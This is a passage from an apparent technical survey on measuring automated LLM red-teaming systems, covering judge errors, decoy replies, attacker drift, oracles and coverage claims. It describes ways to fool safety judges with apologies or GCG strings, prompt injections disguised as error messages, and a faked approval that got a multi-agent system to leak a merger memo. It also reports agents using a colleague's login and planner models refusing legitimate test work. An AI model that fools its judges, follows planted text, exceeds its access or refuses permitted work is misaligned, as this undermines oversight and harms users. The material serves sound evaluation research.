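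Combining judges did not solve the problem either. The average of their scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings, and on several requests almost all the judges agreed and were wrong. When three judges were all wrong about a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too. One judge was right on only 17% of such replies and another on 30%. Erez and colleagues also found that a majority vote of three models was 88.1% accurate, slightly less than Grok 4.1 alone.

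The paper's title is too pessimistic about judges in general, because the human readers saw only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which make up most of many runs and are easy to classify. A judge that does no better than chance on the contested replies could still be right about most of a transcript.

But the contested replies determine the ASR. The paper counts 1,437 of the labelled replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, which would mean that 78% of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts were wrong. The paper reverses the percentages, but it also states that low scores were the most common, which fits the counts.

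The HarmBench classifier did far better in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), which compared it with human labels on 596 replies and found it right on 90% of them. Those replies came from a dataset that HarmBench's developers had built to validate this classifier. The difference between 90% and 45% suggests that a judge has no single error rate that a tester can apply to any run.

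### Replies that mislead the judge

Gao also tested how easily added text can change a verdict. He took harmful replies that each judge had correctly identified and put harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. The additions were an opening refusal, pleasantries before and after, a claim that the material was educational, and a claim that it was dialogue from a novel.

In the table, precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that are correct. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels "harmful". The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts that changed to "harmless".

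| Judge | Precision | True-positive rate | Changed by an opening refusal | Changed by at least one addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 39% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 88% | 100% |

Two annotators checked 80 of the changed verdicts, and all 80 replies still contained the harmful content. In two cases, the opening refusal also misled one annotator.

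Such errors make the ASR too low, because a target that apologises and then complies looks safe. Decoys make it too high, but Gao did not test them, so the classifier's resistance to an opening refusal is not evidence that it would recognise a decoy. Gao also used GCG, with access to the classifier's weights, to find strings that changed 21 of 30 correct verdicts. An ordinary target is unlikely to produce such strings, but a model trained against an open judge might learn to.

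The three chat models in the table are small, Gao did not tune their instructions, and the last row is based on only 16 replies. Larger judges may do much better. A tester can easily check by adding an apology to some replies known to be harmful and running the judge again.

### An attacker that searches until the judge errs

Suppose the target will never fulfil a certain goal, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmless replies. The attacker makes up to 20 independent tries, stopping when the judge accepts one. The judge correctly rejects all 20 replies with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it marks the impossible goal as achieved about 64% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates and numbers of tries.

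| Judge's false-positive rate per try | 1 try | 20 tries | 90 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 60% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 12% | 12% | 92% | over 99% |

PAIR made at most 90 tries per goal. Even over 20 tries, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.25% or less to keep the chance of a false success below 5%.

The calculation assumes the judge's errors are independent. If the judge misreads only certain kinds of goal, extra tries on the other goals don't make a scoring error more likely. If the attacker receives the judge's scores and rewrites its prompts to raise them, it may trigger an error in fewer tries than the table suggests.

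Repetition alone can produce a very high attack success rate (ASR). *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attack that sends the same request many times. A check for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 100%, a Qwen3 judge with a scoring guide gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave 42%. The manual figure suggests that repetition does break some targets, so a tester can't dismiss every success that comes after many attempts as a judge's mistake.

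Schwinn and colleagues found a similar problem with Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and picks the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives, and the lowest afterwards.

Multi-turn attackers have the same weakness if an in-loop judge decides when they stop. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such an attack ends whenever the judge accepts, and may exploit the judge without breaking the target.

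The researchers tested each in-loop judge's consistency by having it judge replies it had just accepted a second time. Crescendo's judge accepted only 82.8% of these replies again, and X-Teaming's accepted 92.0%. Both judges were versions of GPT-4o, whose answers can vary even on the setting meant to remove randomness. Many of the changes were large. Crescendo's judge accepts a reply at 80 or more out of 100, and when it reversed itself, the new score was 0 in 71% of cases.

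A second judge model rejected even more successes. The trained attackers TRACE and TROJail stop when the HarmBench classifier counts a reply as a success, but the second judge confirmed only 61.6% of TRACE's successes and 51.6% of TROJail's. A stricter definition of success may explain part of this gap, and the second judge also makes mistakes.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes a similar check with a panel of five judge models from different companies. A success counted only if at least four of them agreed. Against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 54.4% of the successes that the in-loop judge had reported for TAP but only 15.5% of those for PAIR. Against Fable 5.1, it confirmed 93.8% of the reported successes for TAP. A tester who measures how often an in-loop judge is right with one attack therefore can't assume the same rate for another. The panel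 can also be wrong, since judges often share mistakes.

Feng and colleagues' solution is to train the attacker to decide for itself when to stop. The run then no longer needs a judge, but a judge still influences the attacker through training, when GPT-4.1 scored the target's replies and the attacker learned to stop once the score reached 0.9 out of 1. The attacker could have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes along with its standards. The researchers did not test the attacker against decoys.

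Their reported ASR still depends on a final judge. In one published transcript, GPT-5.4 offers to describe an attack on voting machines in a "non-operational, story-safe way". After one more request, it gives its last reply, which all three final judges count as a jailbreak. The paper prints only the beginning and end of each reply, so readers can't check whether the judges were right.

A separate final judge can remove many false successes if its mistakes are independent of the in-loop judge's. If two such judges each wrongly accept 5% of harmless replies, both accept the same harmless reply only 0.25% of the time. If both must accept a reply before the attacker stops, the chance of a false success in 20 tries falls from 64% to 5%. But if the second judge repeats 70% of the first one's mistakes, the chance is still 51%. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted replies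 for each goal instead of stopping at the first. This gives the final judge, or a human reader, more evidence on whether the attacker achieved the goal.

### Correcting the score for known errors

If a tester knows how often the judge is wrong, simple algebra can correct the ASR. Let p be the true success rate, t the judge's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it wrongly accepts. The judge accepts a share t of the real successes and a share f of the failures, so the observed rate is

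observed rate = t · p + f · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The table applies the formula to an observed ASR of 30% and a judge that catches 90% of real successes.

| False-positive rate | Corrected ASR |
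|---|---|
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 28% | 3% |
| 35% | −9% |

The correction is small for a judge with few false positives. When the false-positive rate is close to the observed ASR, a small change in that rate changes the corrected ASR a lot. The true ASR cannot be negative, so if the corrected ASR is further below zero than chance could explain, the error rates do not apply to that run.

Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This can go badly wrong if the precision comes from another dataset, because precision depends on the share of attacks that really succeed. Gao's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 16% for the HarmBench classifier. In a run where 5% of attacks succeed, that classifier would give an ASR of about 20%. Multiplying by its published precision of 84% gives 17%, while the formula gives 5%. The simpler correction works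 well if the precision comes from people checking a sample of the replies that the judge accepted in the same run, and if the judge misses few real successes.

Researchers can underestimate the error in a score even when they publish their judge's error rates. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), the same judge guides the attacker and produces the score. On 279 conversations labelled by people, its false-positive rate was about 12%, and it missed about 15% of real violations. *ATTCK-R* puts the resulting error in the attack success rate (ASR) at about 2.5 points in either direction. At these rates, if the true ASR is p, the observed ASR exceeds it by 0.12 − 0.27p, which stays within 2.5 points only if p is between 35% and 54%. If the target never failed, the observed ASR would be about 12%.

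The judge's error rates are also estimates. Suppose the judge accepted 20 of 100 replies that people had labeled harmless. The 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is about 13% to 29%. With the observed ASR of 30% from the table above, the corrected ASR could be anywhere from 1% to 22%. The observed ASR is itself uncertain in a small test. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 75 successes in 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate between 42% and 58%, before accounting for judge error.

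The judge's error rates must also use the same unit as the ASR. If the tester reports the share of goals broken in 20 tries, a false-positive rate of 5% per reply becomes 64% per goal. An observed ASR of 70% would then mean a true rate of only about 16%, assuming the judge misses no real successes. When the correction is this large, it is better to have people read the reply that the judge counted as a success for each goal.

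### Why decoys invalidate the correction

The formula works only if the judge's error rates during the run match the ones the tester measured. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) checks this for unusual attacks that are hidden in codes and images by comparing its judge, GPT-5-mini, with human labels on the replies. The judge marked 5% of the harmless replies as harmful and missed 23% of the harmful ones.

Decoys are a more serious problem than an unusual format. A judge seldom accepts an ordinary refusal but often accepts a decoy like ProAct's. Both are harmless, so both belong to the group from which a tester calculates the false-positive rate. If d is the share of decoys among the harmless replies, the rate for the whole run is

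f = (1 − d) · f₀ + d · f_d

where f₀ is the judge's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless replies and f_d is its rate on decoys. Suppose a tester measures f₀ as 4% on a set without decoys. The target then sends decoys in 40% of its harmless replies, and the judge accepts 64% of them. The false-positive rate in the run is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 64%, or 28%.

If the observed ASR is 30% and the judge still catches 90% of real successes, the true ASR is 3%. But a tester who puts the old 4% false-positive rate into the formula gets 30%, the same as the uncorrected score. The correction then seems to confirm a result that is about ten times too high, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

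A fixed correction for decoys won't solve this, because the tester usually doesn't know what share of the harmless replies are decoys. If the share were 20% instead of 40%, the same observed ASR would mean a true ASR of 19%. The share may also differ between attacks, since an attacker that asks more openly may trigger the defence more often. Ranking two attacks by their corrected ASRs could then put them in the wrong order.

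The tester therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates on the run itself. People can label separate random samples of the replies that the judge accepted and rejected. The tester can then weight each sample by the number of replies it represents to estimate directly how many replies were really harmful. This estimate doesn't account for goals that the attacker abandoned after accepting a decoy.

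Human labels help only if the labelling rule separates decoys from real answers. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. That rule is sensible for studying refusals, but a labeller following it could reasonably mark a convincing false recipe as harmful. When a run may contain decoys, labellers need to judge whether the reply contains what the attacker wanted, which may require an expert or an oracle (a check of what actually happened).

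## Testing the red-teaming system before relying on it

Labelling a finished run shows how many of the reported successes were real. It can't show how many weaknesses the attacker missed because a decoy stopped it or it drifted, since nobody knows how many weaknesses the target has. To measure these misses, a tester can first run the whole system (attacker, in-loop judge and final judge) on targets whose weaknesses are known.

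*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an auditing tool this way. The tool looks for prompt injections hidden in the emails, web pages and documents that an AI agent reads. The researchers ran it on benchmarks with known injections and measured its recall (the share of the injections it found) and its precision (the share of its reports that were correct). A red-teaming system needs similar measurements, because it can miss real weaknesses and report ones that don't exist.

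### Five checks, in order

1. Run the system on a target with planted weaknesses. A shop's assistant might, for example, give out an address to anyone who claims to be the courier and quotes an order number. Some weaknesses should give way to a single message and others only after several turns, since an attacker that drifts at turn five will find only the easy ones. Try each weakness by hand first to confirm that it works.
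2. Run the system on a sound target that returns decoy answers. The target should be unable to fail, however clever the attack. An assistant with no access to customer data can't reveal a real address, but it can make one up. Every success the system reports here is false.
3. Add the same decoys to the weak target and compare the results with those from step 1. The decoys should replace only refusals. If they also replaced the harmful answers, they would remove the planted weaknesses.
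4. Read a random sample of the transcripts for drift, including those of failed attacks.
5. Replay the reported successes. An attacker with an empty context repeats the successful approach on a freshly reset target, and an oracle or a person checks the result.

The goals, budget and instructions must stay the same throughout, because a small change to an attacker's material can shift the score by itself.

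If one target contains many weaknesses, the attacker may keep finding the easiest one. PI-Hunter temporarily blocks each injection it finds, which pushes the search towards the others. A simpler approach is to make several copies of the target and plant one weakness in each.

For step 4, the reader should not know what the judge decided. Lim and Neo (2026) checked three judges this way in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. An annotator read 30 audits without seeing the verdicts or the target models' names. The annotator agreed with two judges on every transcript that contained enough evidence to decide, but with the third on only 7 of 10. The third judge followed its written rule and counted any file edit as misbehavior, while the annotator had ignored edits to comments and documentation. A tester should therefore write down what counts as drift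 before reading any transcripts.

Lim and Neo deliberately included borderline cases, which helps expose unclear rules. A random sample is better for estimating how common drift is. If 10% of attempts drift, a random sample of 30 will include at least one that drifted about 96% of the time.

In step 5, a decoy may reproduce more reliably than a real success, because a defence can send the same false answer every time, while a real weakness may work only once in ten tries. The replay is therefore of little use without the independent check. In a long conversation, the target's new replies may no longer fit the old messages, so the new attacker should get a description of the approach and write its own messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning attacks that pass this check into automatic tests that every new version of the target must pass.

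### One example worked through

In this invented example, a tester makes 40 copies of a shop's assistant and plants one weakness in each. The red-teaming system attacks each copy once without decoys and once with them. It also attacks a sound version 40 times. For the weak copies, an oracle compares any address in the replies with the customer database. For the sound version, the table gives the number of successes the system itself reports.

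| Target | Result | Share (95% interval) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no decoys | 24 of 40 weaknesses found | 60% (45–74%) | How often the system finds a weakness of this kind |
| Weak, with decoys | 10 of 40 weaknesses found | 25% (14–40%) | How often it still does so when decoys can mislead it |
| Sound, with decoys | 14 successes reported in 40 runs | 35% (22–50%) | How often it reports a weakness that doesn't exist |

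A 60% score means that the system misses about four in ten weaknesses even when nobody tries to mislead it, so it isn't good enough to show that a real product is safe. The tester reads the 16 failed attempts to find out why they failed. Suppose that in three of them a connection fault kept the messages from reaching the assistant, in six the attacker drifted, and in seven the attacker kept trying but failed. Only the last seven are a reason to look for a stronger attacker. In the 31 attempts that remain after excluding the other nine, the system found 77% of the weaknesses. It might get close to that rate overall if the tester fixed the connection and the drift, provided that those nine attempts were no harder than the rest.

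Decoys cut the number of weaknesses found from 24 to 10. Because both runs contain the same weaknesses, the tester can compare the results for each one. Suppose nine of the ten weaknesses found with decoys were also found without them. Then 15 were found only without decoys, and one was found only with them. If decoys had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 tests. A better final judge would not recover the 15, because the attacker never exploited them with decoys present, but an attacker that checks each apparent success might find them.

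The 14 false successes are a reason not to publish the system's own attack success rate (ASR) for any target that might use decoys. To check whether decoys caused them, the tester should run the sound target again with plain refusals. If the system then reports two successes in 40 runs, decoys probably caused most of the 14. If it reports 14 again, the judge is unreliable even on ordinary replies. The tester should not use the 35% false-success rate in the correction formula for another target, because that target may send decoys more or less often.

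Suppose the tester adds a check on apparent successes and repeats all three runs. The system finds 23 weaknesses without decoys and 21 with them, and reports one false success. The check has worked, and the drop from 24 to 23 without decoys is too small to matter. If that number had fallen to 12, the check would probably be rejecting real successes.

Even the original system is useful for finding faults, because a weakness is real if an oracle confirms it, no matter how many others the system misses. The poor results matter most when the system finds nothing.

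A tester can plant only weaknesses that someone has thought of, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Reintroducing faults that the developer found and fixed in earlier versions would make the test more realistic, but the 60% would still apply only to weaknesses similar to those tested.

### Oracles in practice

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing red-teaming services. It contains 46 attack scenarios across 10 open-source applications built around AI agents, including an email assistant, a trading agent and a home-automation system. Each scenario sets out a starting state, a security policy, a goal that would violate the policy, and what the attacker may do, and includes an oracle that inspects the application afterwards.

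In one scenario, the attacker is a seller who can post a product review but can't see customers' orders. The attacker tries to get a shopper's agent to email them the shopper's data. The agent reads the review while doing an ordinary task, and the oracle searches the agent's outgoing email for real customer data. The attack doesn't count if the agent only claims to have sent the data.

Several features of the design would be useful in any test:

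- The oracle has administrative access that the attacker lacks, so the attacker can't read or change the evidence.
- The oracle records the state of the application before the agent acts. In the banking application, this stops it from counting the attacker's own preparations as damage done by the agent.
- The benchmark stores the service's own verdict separately, so a tester can see where it disagrees with the oracle.
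- Delivery failures and timeouts do not count as successful resistance by the target.

Some systems give the oracle's findings to the attacker during the run. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) describes an attacker that disguises an unsafe operation as a testing or debugging task and revises it using feedback from an oracle. Using an oracle should prevent most false successes, since a convincing reply is no longer enough to count as a success. But its feedback may also tell the attacker things an outsider would not know, such as whether a hidden file has changed. The score could then overstate the danger from outsiders, although the extra information helps if the aim is to find as many faults as possible.

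GreyZone can connect to four red-teaming services, but Zhou and colleagues have so far reported on only one, Promptfoo. In both case studies, Promptfoo used the Crescendo strategy, which gradually escalates requests, and posed as a user called Alice.

In one case, the target was Letta Code, a coding agent that answered requests in a private code repository. Promptfoo had ten messages to get it to post a secret API key. The agent refused, but agreed to try the key on the repository's server and reported that the server had rejected it. Promptfoo used this rejection as a pretext to ask for the full request header, which contained the key. The agent recognised the trick and refused, as it did when Promptfoo asked for the key's byte values or for the key in fragments. The attack failed, and the oracle found no key in any of the ten replies.

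However, the agent had posted part of a hash of the key, which is a string calculated from the key. This reveals very little about the key, and the oracle searched only for the key itself. An oracle's result doesn't depend on anyone's account of what happened, but it can miss harm that the oracle's designer didn't think to look for.

The other case involved Clawith, a workplace system with several agents. An agent called Morty served a group chat, and a private agent called Meeseeks held a confidential memo about a merger. Promptfoo had five messages. Morty refused at first and asked for proof of permission, so in the fourth message Alice quoted an approval she said came from the project lead. Morty accepted it without checking. Alice then told Morty to contact Meeseeks directly. Morty's request left out who wanted the information and the earlier dispute over access, and Meeseeks sent everything.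 Morty posted the bid ceiling, the contact and the deadline to the group, where the oracle found all three.

In both cases, Promptfoo adapted to the replies in an ordinary way, and its goal stayed the same. It used the rejected key as a new excuse, and it worked out what to fake from Morty's request for permission.

Zhou and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. One run in each of two applications doesn't show how often Promptfoo succeeds or how it compares with the other services. The Letta Code result also doesn't show whether the agent was robust or Promptfoo was too weak. Testing Promptfoo on a version of the agent with a planted weakness would help settle that.

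### Scoring the auditor separately from the target

An oracle that checks only the target's behavior won't detect that the attacker has stopped attacking. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* by scoring the attacker separately. They were trying to make Petri audits look less like tests, and needed to know whether the auditor (Petri's name for the attacker) still carried out its assigned test.

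Two judge models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each read every transcript with the auditor's original instruction and rated from 1 to 10 how well the auditor had followed it. An auditor that gave the target a fair chance to misbehave could get a high score even if the target refused. It lost points if it gave up too early or changed the test. It also lost points for hinting at the behavior under test when the aim was to see what the target would do unprompted. The researchers averaged the two ratings and converted the result to a 0-to-1 scale. They scored the target's behavior separately.

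A tester can read the two scores together like this:

| Auditor's conduct | Target's behavior | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Harmful | The target has a weakness, if an independent check confirms it |
| Good | Safe | The target resisted this attack |
| Poor | Harmful | The target has a weakness, though perhaps not the one under test |
| Poor | Safe | The attempt says little about the target and needs repeating |

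The scores also provide rare evidence of attackers leaving their task during real audits. In one experiment, the auditor had 235 turns and could start a new branch of the conversation by going back and trying another approach. Its average score was between 0.85 and 0.88 on the first branch, depending on the target, but fell to between 0.68 and 0.81 on the second and between 0.43 and 0.52 from the fourth onwards. Scores fell partly because later branches often contained only part of an audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues also suggest that the auditor treated the audit as finished and began to vary its approach. This explanation doesn't require any influence from the target, so the decline is better evidence that long runs are risky than that targets steer auditors.

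Another experiment shows that comments from another model can distract an auditor from its task. To make the audits more realistic, the researchers had a separate copy of the target model criticise each of the auditor's planned actions. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the auditor's score fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The researchers then reran ten audit instructions that had led to large drops, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The score recovered only when Opus wrote the criticism.

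About 9% of GPT-5.5's comments mentioned the specific goal of the audit, compared with 49% of Opus's. These reminders of the goal may have helped the auditor stay on task. But Opus also refused more often to comment on high-stakes actions, which left more of the auditor's plans unchanged. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Nobody compared the models' scores for the auditor with human ratings. The researchers chose the two judge models using 65 transcripts that a person had rated on a different question, whether the target said it suspected a test. On that question, the two judges' average score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings, compared with 0.16 for GPT-5.4 with Petri's standard instructions. A tester who picks an older or cheaper judge could get almost meaningless scores.

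Judges also sometimes refuse to rate transcripts. When the researchers asked the same two models to describe the auditor's methods in more detail, Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts, mostly about dangerous weapons or hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. If a tester drops the unrated transcripts, the sample loses many of the attacks that matter most. The judge also reads the target's replies, so a decoy that convinced the attacker might convince the judge that the attacker had succeeded. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

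An auditor can follow its instructions and still not give the target a real chance to fail. Lim and Neo had an auditor continue real coding sessions for up to three exchanges. In one scenario, the target's own login stopped working and a colleague's login was in a nearby file. The three target models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of runs. In some of the other runs, the target never ran a command that would have revealed the login, so those runs didn't test whether it would use it. Lim and Neo suggest also scoring the quality of the audit. Ordinary software could do part of that here by searching the target's tool output for the login.

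### Comparing the safeguards

A tester who finds a fault in the system can choose among several remedies. In the table, "measured" means researchers have tested the effect itself, "indirect" means they measured something similar, and "reasoned" means the only support is argument.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the target's replies before the attacker reads them | Copying the target's tone or obeying planted orders | Lost detail and an extra model call per turn | Reasoned |
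| Restating the goal every turn | Drift | A few more tokens and perhaps more refusals | Indirect |
| Resetting the context | Carrying drift or a false belief into the next attempt | Attacks that need a long conversation must start again | Indirect for drift, reasoned for false beliefs |
| Isolating the attacker's tools | Theft of keys and damage to the tester's systems | Setting up a separate environment, and fewer usable tools | Reasoned for isolation alone |
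| Using attackers from different families | Blind spots that one attacker shares with the target | Running the test more than once | Indirect and mixed |
| Keeping the final judge out of the loop | Inflated scores from an attacker that exploits the judge's mistakes | Another judge or human labels | Measured, but only for some attacks |

Summarising moves the problem to another model. The summariser reads the same text, so a decoy could mislead it too, and it might then report a false success more convincingly. It could also remove details that the attacker needs. In the Clawith attack, Promptfoo succeeded by supplying the permission that Morty had asked for, and a short summary such as "the target refused" would have left out that request. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a hacking agent, RedTeamLLM, that alternates between summarising and acting. It uses summaries to repair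 plans and save space in the context, so it is not evidence that summarising prevents steering.

Restating the goal is easy enough to try in every system. The comments in the realism experiment give some evidence that it helps, as does the finding that structured replies reduced role confusion. It can't help much against decoys, because they make the attacker mistake a failure for a success without making it lose track of its goal.

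Scores fall on later branches, which is a reason to start a new audit with an empty context instead of letting one auditor keep retrying. But nobody has compared the two approaches under the same budget, and resetting does little against a target that sends the same decoy every time.

Isolating tools protects the tester more than it protects the score. A trap like AgentTrap could steal little from an attacker that holds only a temporary key with a low spending limit, but the attacker would still act on the false claim about the target and waste its attempts. CAI's developers tested their layers of defence together, so their results don't show how much isolation alone would achieve.

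Switching the attacker to a different model family is worthwhile if shared mistakes are the concern, though strong models from rival companies also share some mistakes. In the realism experiment, replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus as the critic kept the auditor closer to its task. The experiment compared only one pair of models, on ten instructions chosen because they had caused trouble, and it tested a critic rather than an attacker.

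The strongest evidence is for keeping the final judge out of the red-teaming loop, since separate judges rejected many of the successes that Feng and colleagues rechecked. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured a related effect. From each long audit, they picked the branch that a model rated most realistic in comparisons with real conversations. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the model judged the chosen branches more realistic than real conversations 26% of the time when they were picked and scored using the same comparisons, but only 18% of the time when they were scored using separate ones. With Opus 4.8, the figure fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for an ordinary audit, so the apparent gain came almost entirely from picking and scoring with the same data.

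In the invented example, the tester would first add the check on apparent successes, because decoys made the system miss 15 weaknesses that a separate final judge can't recover. The next safeguard would be restating the goal, because six attempts drifted from it. The tester would add one safeguard at a time and repeat the runs on the weak and sound targets to see whether each one helps enough to justify keeping it. The tester also needs to repeat the runs whenever the provider updates the attacker or judge model, since an update can change how easily a decoy fools it.

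## What a clean result and a coverage claim can support

Trials on weak and sound targets show how much a red-teaming system misses. When the same system attacks a real product and finds nothing, developers often make a coverage claim, for example that they tested ten risk areas with a dozen attack techniques. Such a claim can be true even if the attacker gave up early in many attempts.

### Four things called coverage

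People use the word "coverage" for at least four counts:

- **Harm categories attempted** are the kinds of damage the attacker tried to cause, such as fraud or a leak of personal data.
- **Attack techniques tried** are its methods, such as role-play or a false claim of authority.
- **Techniques that worked** are the methods with at least one confirmed success.
- **Valid attempts completed** are the attempts that reached the target, pursued the assigned goal to the end and were free of steering.

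In this invented example, a tester makes two runs of 300 attempts each against a target with some real weaknesses. One run has no steering, and the other has steering in 120 of its attempts.

| Count | No steering | 120 attempts steered |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories attempted | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Techniques tried | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Techniques that worked | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Valid attempts completed | 300 of 300 | 180 of 300 |

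The category and technique counts stay the same because the attacker usually sends its opening message before it reads anything misleading. If it tries role-play in the fraud category and accepts a decoy on the next turn, the log still contains a role-play attempt at fraud. A coverage claim based on the top two rows would be identical for both runs.

Even without steering, those two rows can hide gaps in coverage. Ten categories and 12 techniques make 120 combinations, so 300 attempts average only 2.5 per combination.

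### Counting the techniques that work

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, present an attacker designed to find many different ways to break a target. AutoPI writes prompt injections for AI agents. It works from PIAtlas, a list the researchers compiled of 34 techniques, which they group into six classes and divide into 132 sub-techniques. A technique here is a way of constructing the planted text, such as disguising it as an error message, whatever the attacker wants to achieve with it. They define coverage as

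technique coverage = techniques with at least one success / techniques on the list

For each scenario, AutoPI searches in three phases:

1. It tries a fixed injection, usually one that comes with the benchmark.
2. A generator model writes one new injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques.
3. The generator rewrites each failed injection up to three times, keeping the same sub-technique and using a judge model's diagnosis of what went wrong.

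This allows up to 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts, but the search stops at the first success. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice, while the attacker wanted it to send Alice a phishing link. The seventh attempt worked, using a fake error message that offered sending the link as the fallback.

The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 scenarios in which a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other methods: PIMiner, which reuses a library of strategies; Climbing the Hill (CtH), which learned to attack through reinforcement learning; and AutoDojo, which uses a language model to improve its injections.

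| Attacker | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques that worked (of 132) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, rewriting only the fixed injection | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| CtH | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | 62.2%, on an easier subset |

For the ASRs, each attacker used roughly the same computing budget or less, except AutoDojo, which used about three times that budget. The coverage figures come from longer runs. On AutoDojo's subset, AutoPI's full search reached 73.6% and CtH reached 96.9%.

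CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search, but more than 99% of its successes included a false claim of authority. A developer who trained a model on those successes alone might teach it to resist only that kind of trick. The two AutoPI rows show the same trade-off, since concentrating on one good injection raised the ASR but lowered coverage.

AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list of techniques that the researchers use to score it, which could favour it. To reduce this problem, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's successful injections from the text alone. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5, so AutoPI's lead over PIMiner was much smaller than 31 against 22. On a measure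 of text similarity that doesn't use the list, AutoPI and PIMiner were about equal with one language model, and PIMiner was ahead with another. The labelling may also have favoured AutoPI slightly, because Claude's safety filter blocked some requests and the researchers left out about 10% of PIMiner's successes and 5% of CtH's.

The results on other tests are less clear. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust target, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and CtH each broke 5. The paper claims 25% to 400% higher class coverage on Haiku because AutoPI succeeded with five classes of technique and its rivals with four, two and one. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark, PIMiner and CtH covered more techniques than AutoPI in samples of eight successes, partly because each of their injections combined several techniques.

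AutoPI's records also show why a technique on a tester's list may not have been properly tested. On IPI Arena, the generator declined some goals and returned nothing usable in 24% of the attempts to write a new injection. Scenarios that AutoPI failed to break therefore received an average of 378 attempts instead of 529. On AgentDojo, only 73% of the successful new injections contained the sub-technique that the generator was told to use. Nobody labelled the failed injections, so it is unknown how many of them contained the assigned sub-technique.

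Counting the techniques that worked is a good way to compare attackers on a target they can break. It doesn't help interpret a clean result, because the best and worst attackers both score 0 of 34 against a target that resists everything.

### A large catalogue and a narrow test

The security company Dreadnode has built an agent that plans and runs attacks from an operator's plain-English instructions. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a catalogue of more than 45 attack methods and 450 transforms, which are ways of rewording or encoding a request. In their case study, the agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. They report an attack success rate (ASR) of 85%.

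The study used only a small part of the catalogue. The agent ran three attack methods (TAP, Crescendo and a relative of TAP called GAP), each alone or with one of four transforms, on 68 goals concerning harmful content and bias. Testing every combination would have taken 1,020 attacks, so at least 346 combinations went untested. Dheekonda and colleagues say that a full assessment would take days, and that nobody can claim complete coverage from a fixed catalogue. They warn that the agent may misunderstand its instructions or choose poor attacks, and that automated judges make mistakes. They have not compared the agent's choices with those of human experts.

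The 85% appears to be the share of attacks that produced a "finding" (573 of 674). The same table lists only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes, so at least 152 findings must come from attacks it counts as refusals. The number of low-severity findings is also 152, which suggests that the 85% includes replies the judge scored as only slightly harmful. The 59.5% may be too high as well, because one Kimi model from Moonshot AI was both attacker and judge.

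In *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to plan a legitimate test because its underlying model treats the operator's goal as harmful. Models with heavy safety training decline to plan attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons, which is why Kimi was used. Tests on weapons and child safety were still in progress.

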